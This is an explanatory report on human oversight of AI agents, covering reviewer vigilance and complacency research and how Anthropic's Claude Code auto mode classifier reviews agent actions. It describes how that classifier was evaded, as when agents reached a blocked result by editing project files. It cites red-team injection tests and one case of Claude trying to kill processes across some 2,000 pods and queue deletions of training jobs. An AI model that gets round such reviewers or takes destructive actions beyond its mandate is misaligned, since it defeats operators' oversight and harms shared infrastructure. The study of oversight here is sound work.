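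Mind wandering probably explains only part of why people miss rare targets. It made people slower to decide that a display contained no target, while low prevalence made them faster. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* also found that people who looked for two targets in the same stream missed the rarer one more often, whereas mind wandering should make them miss both. Reviewers may therefore miss rare harms both because their attention drifts during long harmless runs and because they look less hard for what they don't expect.

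### A system that is usually right

Automation complacency is checking a system less because it has usually been right. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) studied it in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by putting 24 adults in a simple flight simulation. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes, and the participants had to catch any that the software missed.

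For half of the participants, the software's reliability was constant. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute period for some of them and nine for the others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. The participants with alternating reliability soon caught more than 80% of the faults that the software missed, while those with constant reliability caught far fewer. In the constant group, it made no significant difference whether the software missed two faults or seven in ten minutes.

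That last result distinguishes complacency from the low-prevalence effect. If rarity had caused the misses, people who had seven faults to catch should have done better than people who had two. Detection seems to have depended instead on whether the software's behaviour gave people a reason to keep checking. When the software stopped correcting faults altogether in the final 20 minutes, the participants used to constant reliability improved but never reached the level of the others.

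Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people in total. The gap opened after about 20 minutes and didn't appear when people only had to watch the gauges. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. So an engineer who approves changes while working on tickets is probably at greater risk than someone who only reviews.

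The software in these experiments was much less reliable than the agents in the example, where 99.5% of the changes that reach a reviewer are harmless. The 1992 report suggests that complacency could also limit performance at reliabilities of 99% and above, but the experiment didn't test this.

A related problem is automation bias, in which people follow wrong advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish it from complacency by the kind of error the system makes. Suppose a routing change would let guest traffic reach the payment system. The reviewer is complacent if the review bundle contains no warning and they don't look for the problem. They show automation bias if the bundle wrongly describes the change as safe and they accept this despite evidence to the contrary, which can happen even when they read every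 line.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. The equivalent in network operations is to assume that a change is safe because no invariant failed.

### Many decisions in a row

Decision fatigue is the idea that making one decision after another wears people down until they fall back on the easiest option. The best-known evidence is a 2011 analysis by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings by eight judges. The judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never by the end. After a meal break, the figure returned to about 65%.

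In the same year, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the order of the cases wasn't random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who succeed less often, tended to come last before a break. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they controlled for legal representation. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner used simulations to show that scheduling could produce part of the decline. Favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break will end their sessions with refusals.

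The underlying theory, that self-control draws on a limited store of mental energy, is also in doubt. When 23 laboratories tested it together in 2016, they found an effect close to zero.

Even if the judges did tire, the study measured how often they said yes, not how often they were wrong. The easiest option for the judges was to refuse, while for a reviewer it is usually to approve. Decision fatigue may still cause misses at an approval gate, but it has the weakest support of the five causes.

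### Which remedy fits which cause

| Cause | After a rest | With more time per review | With more harmful changes in the stream | After seeing an agent fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Recovers, then declines again | No lasting gain | Some gain, because there is more to respond to | Brief gain |
| Habituation | Little change | Little change | Gain for the kinds of change that prove harmful | Gain for the kind of change that failed |
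| Low-prevalence effect | Little change | Little change | Large gain | Brief gain |
| Automation complacency and bias | Little change | Gain if it removes competing tasks | Little gain if the agent's error rate is constant | Partial recovery |
| Decision fatigue (disputed) | Full recovery | Little change | Little change | Little change |

Experiments directly support only some of these predictions: that rest helps with the vigilance decrement, that more frequent targets reduce low-prevalence misses but a compulsory delay doesn't, and that people partly recover from complacency after a failure. The other predictions follow from how each cause is supposed to work.

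Giving every reviewer a break after two hours should reduce misses from the vigilance decrement. But a rested reviewer still expects the next change to be harmless, because nearly all of them are. An operator can correct this expectation without letting in more real harm by planting known harmful items (seeded tests). For complacency, the remedy with the longest record is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this remedy as well established.

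The causes also reinforce each other. An agent that is nearly always right makes harmful changes rare, fills the queue with familiar changes and gives the reviewer good reason to trust it. Removing one cause may therefore improve the detection rate only slightly, so a disappointing trial doesn't prove that the operator chose the wrong cause.

### When the skill itself fades

Reviewers can also miss a problem because they don't know enough to recognise it. In her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can take this knowledge away. Designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill that comes from practice, but the system now does the work that used to provide it. The failures that reach a person are also the unusual ones, so they require more skill than the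 everyday work did.

Problems caused by reviewers' lack of hands-on experience may not appear for years. An engineer who has configured routers by hand for a decade can see that a routing weight looks wrong, but a recruit who has only ever approved agents' changes may not know what a wrong weight does to traffic. In signal detection theory, the recruit has low sensitivity, which neither rest nor extra time will raise.

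Some of the best recent evidence comes from medicine. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before the AI arrived, the doctors found such growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

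Mitchell and colleagues argue more broadly that, with AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". They cite studies of lost skill and weaker critical thinking, reports from developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who write essays with a language model. Most of this evidence is about people who let AI do a task for them. Reviewing an agent's work may erode skill less, because a thorough review is itself practice, but it may erode skill just as much if the reviewer only skims. Brain connectivity during essay writing is also weak evidence of whether an engineer can spot a bad route.

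Mitchell and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the problems found so far will pass as people adapt to agents. First, people learned when to trust search engines and autocomplete, but a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a plan of many steps is under way. Second, reports of fading attention and skill are already accumulating. Third, agents are changing faster than people can get used to them.

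The comparison with search engines is their strongest reply. Most reports of fading attention are self-reports, and rapid change could also help reviewers if newer agents are easier to check. But the experiments on rare targets and complacency suggest a more serious problem with the objection, because the people in them did adapt. They learned that targets were rare or that the software behaved consistently, and they adjusted their effort. A reviewer who sees one harmful change in 200 will probably adapt by looking less closely.

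### The 110th routing change of the night

An engineer in the example network approves the 110th routing change of the night, which is harmful. At 15 changes an hour, the engineer is seven hours and twenty minutes into the shift and has already made 109 decisions. Many of the changes looked alike, and the agents have been right nearly every time. There is also a 58% chance that none of the earlier changes was harmful. Each of these conditions could help explain the mistake.

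Before blaming any of these causes, the operator should check whether anyone could have caught the problem. It can mix the same review bundle in with other changes and give them to several rested engineers who don't know the outcome. If most of them approve it too, the bundle or a lack of skill probably caused the miss.

If most reviewers refuse the change, one reviewer's miss may still be due to chance, since even the attentive reviewer in the first table approves 16% of harmful changes. Wolfe and Choi (2025) report in *Error-prone states in visual search* that people looking for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of clearly visible targets, and that missing a target once hardly affects whether they miss it again in the same display. So the engineer catching the problem the next morning doesn't prove that tiredness caused the miss.

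To tell the causes apart, an operator needs records of many changes, including harmful ones that reviewers approved. If the vigilance decrement or decision fatigue is the main cause, reviewers should catch a smaller share of harmful changes as a shift goes on. If they do as badly on their tenth change as on their 110th, neither is the main cause. If their performance does fall, the operator can compare busy and quiet nights at the same hour, because decision fatigue should depend on the number of decisions and the vigilance decrement on the time on watch.

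Habituation can be tested by comparing familiar and unfamiliar changes at the same point in the shift. The low-prevalence effect should make reviewers miss rare kinds of harm more often than common ones on the same night, if both are equally easy to recognise. Complacency should lead to more misses for agents with a long clean record, especially when the engineer is also handling tickets. The engineer should also open less of the evidence in these cases, which can be checked in the logs. Automation bias should lead to more misses when the bundle contains a false assurance than when it omits the matter.

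The rate at which an engineer refuses harmless changes also helps explain a drop in the detection rate. If both rates fall, the engineer has become more reluctant to refuse changes. If refusals of harmless changes stay level or rise while detection falls, the engineer has become worse at telling harmful changes from harmless ones.

Few operators will have enough data for all these comparisons. Suppose reviewers stop 84% of harmful changes in the first half of a shift and 50% in the second. The operator needs about 30 harmful changes from each half to establish this difference by the usual statistical standards. The four reviewers together receive 2.4 harmful changes per shift, so collecting 60 takes 25 shifts for this comparison alone. For a single engineer, it would take 100 shifts.

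## People and automated reviewers compared on AI agents' actions

Harmful changes are rare, so an operator who waits for them needs weeks to collect enough for a comparison. Anthropic planted them instead to compare two modes of Claude Code, its coding agent, which writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, the user approves most commands before they run. In auto mode, an automated reviewer (a program that allows, blocks or escalates an agent's actions) decides instead. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), people stopped 13.6% of the planted commands and auto mode stopped 89%.

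### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study, not on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

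Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

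In this study, adding the testers' review to auto mode would have stopped only six more commands, for a total of 943, or 89.6%. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. If the testers and auto mode had made mistakes independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, rather than six, so some commands were apparently harder for both.

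Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Fatigue, habituation or growing trust in the agent could explain the decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people. The late group may contain more careless testers, because people who click through prompts without reading reach the fiftieth sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor placed the command at random, which would settle the question.

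The early rate is more surprising because testers who had seen few prompts still approved five out of six dangerous commands. Most of the problem therefore existed before they had much time to tire.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which makes it harder to say what kind of failure this was. If they refused 3% of them, the rate at which Claude Code's users refuse permission prompts in general, their sensitivity (d′) would be about 0.8, and they could hardly tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. Training might help with that. If they refused only one harmless command in a thousand, the same detection rate would imply a sensitivity of about 2, as high as that of the attentive reviewer in the earlier example. Training would do little in that case, because the testers could already recognise danger but almost never refused anything.

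The testers' background matters for the same reason. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers". The caption of the chart reproduced in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls them "paid developers". Someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognise a destructive command. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than an engineer would be with a live system. But they had some advantages over people at work, because they knew they were being evaluated and the commands were clearly dangerous.

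Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and whether the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This result is consistent with the experiment but adds only a little evidence, because users chose their own mode. If cautious people keep manual mode for their riskiest work, manual mode will look worse even if their reviews are good.

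### What an approval rate can and can't show

Anthropic's March 2026 figures show that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, and its August figures show 97%. Most prompts may deserve approval, so such rates don't prove that nobody reads them, although people often cite them as proof. In the network with 50 agents, where one change in 200 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5%. If the four reviewers approved 97%, they would refuse about 14 of the 480 changes in a shift, and those 14 might include every harmful change or none.

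The rise from 93% to 97% is just as ambiguous. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have improved. The mix of people who still see prompts may also have changed, because some users have moved to auto mode. Only a test with known harmful actions can separate these explanations.

The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes for whole tasks, compared with 3% of its requests to run a single action. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely, which is plausible because a plan arrives before the work starts and uses ordinary language. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and a developer may reject a harmless one because they prefer a different design. The difference does show that Claude Code's users are willing to say no when they have an opinion. Anthropic planted no harmful plans, so it did not test whether users would notice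 a harmful step in one.

Users' settings are better evidence that people want to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off altogether. Without an automated reviewer, then, many users would realistically have no reviewer.

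Reports of actual damage support this. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 about agents that destroyed, altered or leaked files, or could have done so. Problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, and a few involved both. Hardly any of the reports involved a tired reviewer who read a clear prompt and missed the danger.

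These counts can't be read as failure rates, because people post about disasters, and a prompt that prevents one leaves nothing to report. Review was also only one of several causes. Zhong and colleagues blame the model in 168 reports and the software around it in 218. But the 31 uninformative prompts show a problem that reviewers can't solve by paying closer attention. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves everything in the script.

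People can also fail when they are making an effort. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 participants supervised an agent, ran tests and inspected its output, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they found the defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked a record of an agent's steps and missed small errors with large consequences. A new display that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions made participants faster and more confident, but not noticeably more accurate.

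### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the automated reviewer as it was in March 2026. When the agent wants to act, the request passes through these steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. Rules that forbid an action or insist on a human decision come before any automated judgement, as Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains. Auto mode suspends rules that are broad enough to let the agent run any code it likes.
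2. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead.
3. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, because version control lets the user review them.
4. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model with written instructions about what to block. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
5. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the action at length and either confirms the block or lifts it.
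6. A blocked action returns to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide. If no person is present, the program stops.

The instructions contain more than 20 rules for blocking actions, covering irreversible destruction and leaks of data, weaker security settings, the use of untrusted code, and interference with other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a program), and the agent tries to delete branches on a shared server. The classifier should block this because the deletion can't be undone and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

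The classifier bases its decisions on the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could mislead it, or the results from the agent's tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. It therefore lacks some relevant facts. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since given the classifier selected facts, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

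Used alone, the first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of a set of real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. Adding the second stage cut unnecessary blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic found that in most of these misses, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. The set contained only 52 actions, so the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

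Auto mode performed much worse when independent researchers tested it on harder requests. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 128 requests from DevOps, the work of running the servers and delivery systems behind software. In each request, the user's goal was clear, but the exact target, the possible extent of the damage or the level of risk was not. The table compares the results with Anthropic's figures.

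| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work by Anthropic's staff, 10,000 actions | – | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user wanted, 52 | 17% | – |
| Artificial attempts to leak data, 1,000 | 5.7% | – |
| Commands planted in the August study, 1,053 | 11% | – |
| Ambiguous DevOps requests from Ji and colleagues, 253 actions | 81% | – |
| The 160 of those actions that the classifier judged | 70.3% | 31.9% |

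Ji and colleagues attribute the gap to a different workload and see no contradiction with Anthropic's figures. Part of the gap comes from step 3, because the classifier never judged edits to project files, which made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the usual command was unavailable, agents got the same effect by editing these files. This should worry network operators. Many of them keep device configurations as files in a version-controlled project and deploy them from there, so an edit to a project file can be the write action.

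Another weakness is that a command's effect may not be clear from its text. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of `make clean`, a standard command that deletes temporary files in one project but could delete the source code in another, depending on a file the command reads. They tested auto mode's rules and two-stage design with models from other companies. On 682 tasks with a built-in hazard, harm occurred in 14.8% of runs, compared with 19.7% without any approval. On 102 tasks where the hazard was hidden inside a tool, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The runs without approval also used different software around the agent, so it is uncertain whether approval caused these small differences.

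Wu and colleagues then replaced the classifier with an approver that could see what each command did. Their system runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records which files it changes and which connections it attempts, and gives the approver a short report. If the approver objects, the system discards the copy. In otherwise identical conditions, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the 682 tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the 102. The report also prevented unnecessary blocks. In a related test on harmless tasks that looked exactly like the dangerous ones, the same model blocked 61.8% without the report and 1.0% with it. The approver had lacked information, and making it stricter would only have blocked more harmless tasks along with the dangerous ones.

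No one outside Anthropic can rerun the comparison with the testers. According to *SteerBench-Work* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, whose coding agent Codex has a similar reviewer, has released an open benchmark based on real incidents for testing these reviewers.

### From coding to network operations

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells the product and says that customers who use auto mode deliver about 25% more code changes. It did commission tests from two outside companies. Apollo Research, a safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic actions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to improve it. The miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%, measured partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude with auto mode.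 But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude with no permission checks, so most of the protection came from the underlying models. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version could stop an agent from running a malicious package that a project's own instructions recommend.

The 13.6% detection rate also comes from a different job. A permission prompt interrupts Claude Code's users while they are programming, and they can dismiss it in a second. The four reviewers in the example network have three minutes for each change, a review bundle and no other task. If they did as badly as the testers, they would stop about one of the roughly seven harmful changes that reach them every three shifts. There is no good reason to expect exactly that rate, but the study shows how low detection can go when a person is asked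 to approve every action.

Auto mode's 89% is also hard to apply to network operations. Anyone who understood the planted commands could see that they were dangerous. In a network, a routing weight of 10 may be safe and a weight of 100 disastrous, and a reviewer cannot tell which from the configuration line alone. The effect depends on the other routers and on the traffic, so two agents can each make a change that is harmless alone and together cause an outage. The effect may also appear only at the evening peak, long after the review. A reviewer that judges one agent's actions from one session is poorly placed to foresee either problem.

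Auto mode also needs a user's request to compare the agent's actions against. In the earlier example of a failing link, the agent was responding to an alarm, not a request. The evidence for its proposal came from packet counters and device logs, the kind of tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. An operator would have to replace the missing request with a written policy on what each agent may change and why. Anthropic's configuration guide describes a partial version of this, in which organisations name the live environments that need protection.

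Wu and colleagues first run the change in a sealed copy, which is harder to do for a network than for a folder of files. Tools such as Batfish can only predict what a change would do. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, an approver that received predicted effects prevented as much harm as one that received observed effects. However, it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless tasks, because the predictions came from a language model and left it uncertain. A formal network model should do better, though nobody has tested one in this role.

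The example closest to network operations comes from Anthropic's systems. During a long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of programs on a shared cluster) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. Auto mode, an automated reviewer, flagged the commands before they ran. Automated review can therefore catch an attack on shared infrastructure, at least when the commands are as drastic as these.

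Experiments with network engineers would be more useful than any of these comparisons. Bilal and colleagues found 28 studies that directly evaluated language models in network or IT operations. None had a long-term study of the people involved as its main contribution, though some may have studied people as a smaller part of the work. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), research on human oversight of AI has the same gap more generally, since most of it consists of artificial checking tasks or theory.

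### The case for ending approval of single actions

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that companies are wrong to treat human approval of agents' actions as the gold standard. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, he compares the approver to an emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day. After weeks of false alarms, the nurse becomes less careful and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to become less attentive in the same way, and quickly.

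Anthropic acted on similar reasoning when it made auto mode the default for individual and team customers from 14 August 2026. Since version 2.1.283, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions start in auto mode on every plan. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. People who approve a long stream of single actions don't check them properly.
2. An automated reviewer stops more of the harmful actions.
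3. A person on top of the automated reviewer adds too little to justify the cost.
4. Approval also serves other purposes, such as making someone responsible, but other arrangements can serve them as well.

The claim about people has the best support, from decades of laboratory work and now from the performance of Anthropic's testers. Brandwine describes people whose work starts out good and becomes poor, while most of the testers did badly from the start. Both patterns are a problem for an operator who relies on approvals.

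Whether an automated reviewer does better than people depends on the actions being reviewed. It did much better on clearly dangerous coding commands. On ambiguous infrastructure requests, auto mode missed four out of five harmful actions, but nobody has tested people on the same requests. The testers' 13.6% comes from a different test, so the two results can't be compared directly.

The evidence that a person adds little is mainly the six commands that testers caught and auto mode missed, and it applies to a person who reviews every action. A person who sees only the actions the automated reviewer can't settle has fewer to judge and more reason to expect trouble, and may well do better. A simulation in *Oversight Has a Capacity* also suggests that sending people fewer actions can be safer. So even if premise 3 is true of blanket approval, it doesn't follow that people should review nothing.

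Amazon itself still uses human approval. In March 2026, after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week, the company increased human involvement, as Fortune reported in Roytburg (2026), *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. An AI agent had drawn inaccurate advice from an outdated internal wiki. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon added reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. These reviews are compatible with Brandwine's objection to repeated approval of an agent's actions, because the senior engineer examines one complete change. They suggest that the company wants a person's judgement when a mistake is expensive.

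### When the agent and its reviewer make the same mistake

An automated reviewer protects the network only against errors it doesn't share with the agent. When auto mode was introduced, its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* lists the same model as one that could serve as the agent. If the agent mistakes a shared server for a test machine because of its name, a reviewer running on the same model may make the same mistake.

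The 89% doesn't measure this risk, because the dangerous commands came from the study's designers rather than from the agent's misjudgements. The 52 real actions did come from Claude, and auto mode missed a larger share of them. In a network, many shared errors can also occur at once. If a faulty update leads all 50 agents to propose the same bad change, a reviewer that accepts the first will probably accept the other 49. An average miss rate of 11% could then mean that the reviewer catches nearly every harmful change for months, then misses all of them in one night.

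Defenders of automated review can reply that people aren't independent of the agent either. Human reviewers read a bundle that the agent assembled, and in Anthropic's study they tended to miss the same commands as auto mode. An operator can also build the automated reviewer on another company's model and hide the agent's explanations from it. But when Wu and colleagues used different companies' models for the agent and the classifier, most of the hidden hazards still got through. Evidence about what the command did helped far more. The risk of shared errors is therefore a strong reason to add a different kind of check, such as a formal network model, and a weaker reason to add a person who reads the same text as the classifier.

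### Who answers for the change

Without an approver, the change record has no name next to the decision. Brandwine addresses this with what he calls "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. If the agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even though they approved none of its steps. IBM warns that keeping humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering", according to The Next Web, because the approver takes the blame for a decision they had no real chance to judge.

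That criticism is reasonable when an engineer must approve a change every few seconds. But Amazon's arrangement can also be unfair, because someone who deploys all 50 agents in the example would answer for 4,800 changes in an eight-hour shift. Holding one person responsible for that many changes makes sense only if they can set the agents' limits, see what the agents do and stop them. It may encourage careful deployment, as Amazon intends, but it doesn't stop any particular change.

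Even where Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to a network agent, supervision by exception could satisfy it. But a supervisor who can't follow what the agents are doing provides no more effective oversight than an approver who clicks without reading. An operator's own procedures may also require a second engineer's approval, whatever the Act requires. Before its outage of February 2024, AT&T's procedures required this approval.

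### Changes that nobody can undo

When a reviewer misses a harmful action, often nobody can repair the damage. Most of the case for automated review depends on the assumption that someone can, which would make an occasional miss tolerable. Zhong and colleagues found permanent loss in 40% of the reports of damaged files where the outcome was known. A leaked password can't be made secret again. In networks, the effects of a change can continue even after it is reversed. AT&T withdrew its faulty change within two hours, but the outage went on for at least another ten.

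One response is to make more actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. It also shows the agent what each command did. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and reversed it. Network operators use staged rollouts and rollback plans for the same purpose. But they can't see what a change to a router does until the router carries live traffic, so the damage may affect customers before anyone reverses it.

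Another response is to forbid the worst actions outright. Auto mode's classifier is designed never to approve sending a company's code or secrets to an outside party, so a user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A network operator could likewise block agents from deleting a core router's configuration. This works only for actions that people can list in advance.

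The companies that defend automated review still rely on people for the rest. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, and it had already written in March that auto mode can't simply replace "careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure". The disagreement is therefore narrower than it appears from the slogans, because both sides can accept that the antenna adjustments go ahead without approval and that the change to a core router waits for an engineer.

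That leaves the engineer with the most dangerous changes, and given the testers' 13.6%, we can't assume an engineer will catch the bad ones. The testers probably weren't reviewing carefully, and an engineer who sees three such changes a day, each with proper evidence, is probably in a different position from someone clicking through their fiftieth prompt. But in *Looks Fine to Me*, careful people also missed hidden defects, and nobody has yet compared careful network reviewers with an automated reviewer on the same changes.

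## How more review can make a system less safe

An operator who worries about what its automated rules let through can make them more cautious, so that more changes go to people. That seems as if it could only help, since every change an engineer reads is another chance to catch a problem. But if engineers catch less as they read more, the extra changes use up attention that the dangerous ones need. The argument has three premises:

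1. A reviewer's detection rate falls as the reviewer's load rises.
2. Every escalated action adds to the load.
3. The extra actions are less often harmful than those already escalated, because a sensible operator escalates the riskiest actions first.

The three premises don't yet show that more review does harm. They could all be true of an operator whose reviewers get slightly worse while the new rules send them many more harmful changes. The argument also needs to show that the decline in the reviewers' performance outweighs the benefit of having them review more of the harmful changes.

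Let *H* be the share of all harmful actions that reach a reviewer, and *R* the reviewers' mean detection rate for those actions. Then:

share of harmful actions that reviewers stop = *H* × *R*

More escalation raises *H* and lowers *R*. It makes the system less safe when their product falls, which happens when *R* falls proportionally faster than *H* rises. Suppose 80% of harmful changes reach reviewers (*H*), who catch 90% of them (*R*) and so stop 72% of the total. More cautious rules then raise *H* to 88%. If *R* drops to 85%, reviewers stop 75% of harmful changes, and the network is safer. If *R* drops to 78%, they stop 69%, and the network is less safe than it was before the change.

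The third premise keeps *H* from rising quickly. If the extra actions were harmful as often as the rest, doubling the queue would double *H*, and reviewers would have to become less than half as good to cancel the gain.

Extra harmless changes can also lower *R* without tiring anyone, because the low-prevalence effect may reduce detection from the first review of the shift. Attackers could also inflate the volume of review, a danger that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions.

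### A simulation with 125 coding actions

*Oversight Has a Capacity*, a preprint from June 2026 by the independent researcher Emre Turan, quantifies the argument. Of 125 actions that a coding agent might take, Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block. Most are hard cases. Many are ambiguous, such as installing a package, and 23 are disguised, such as a deletion command hidden in encoded text. Another 12 look alarming but are harmless.

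An automated reviewer gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules score the clear cases and a language model scores the rest. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the others go to a person. Turan assigned these costs to the outcomes:

| Correct label | Allowed automatically | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

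The table assumes that the person never makes a mistake. On that assumption, escalating almost everything gave the lowest penalty, partly because Turan weighted one missed catastrophe as heavily as 50 unnecessary interruptions. A smaller ratio would favour less escalation.

Turan then replaced the perfect reviewer with one who tires. The reviewer's detection rate *r* depends on the load, which is the number of actions reviewed so far:

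*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − capacity))

This reviewer catches everything until the load reaches their capacity. Each further review then costs two percentage points, until the rate reaches 20% and stays there. With a capacity of 50, the reviewer catches 80% of dangerous actions at the 60th review and 20% from the 90th on. The simulation gave these results, where "dangerous" covers every action that wasn't safe:

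| Reviewer's capacity | Safest escalation rate | Dangerous actions that got through at that rate | Dangerous actions that got through with everything escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The last row illustrates the size condition. With everything escalated, *H* is 100%, so *R* is 61%. At the safest rate, reviewers stop 78% of dangerous actions, so *R* is at least 78%. *R* therefore rose by more than a quarter, enough to outweigh the dangerous actions the automated reviewer let through.

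However, Turan assumed the fatigue curve. No person reviewed anything in the simulation, and Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption. The table illustrates what would happen if people tired in this way, but it is not evidence that they do. The simulation also made two-thirds of the actions dangerous, compared with one in 200 of the changes that reach reviewers in the network with 50 agents.

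Turan also tested whether reviewers agree on which actions are risky. The reviewers were personas played by a language model, which was told to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic persona called 87 actions safe, while the cautious one called only 45 safe. Real engineers probably disagree too, but the personas disagreed at least partly because of Turan's instructions, so the 0.52 can't be used as an estimate of how much engineers agree.

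### Halving the queue

In the example network, each of the four reviewers judges 120 changes a shift. Suppose they tire according to Turan's formula with a capacity of 50, and harmful changes arrive evenly through the shift. A reviewer then catches every harmful change among the first 50 changes, an average of 59% among the next 40, and 20% among the last 30, or about 66% over the whole shift. A reviewer who judges only 60 changes catches about 98%.

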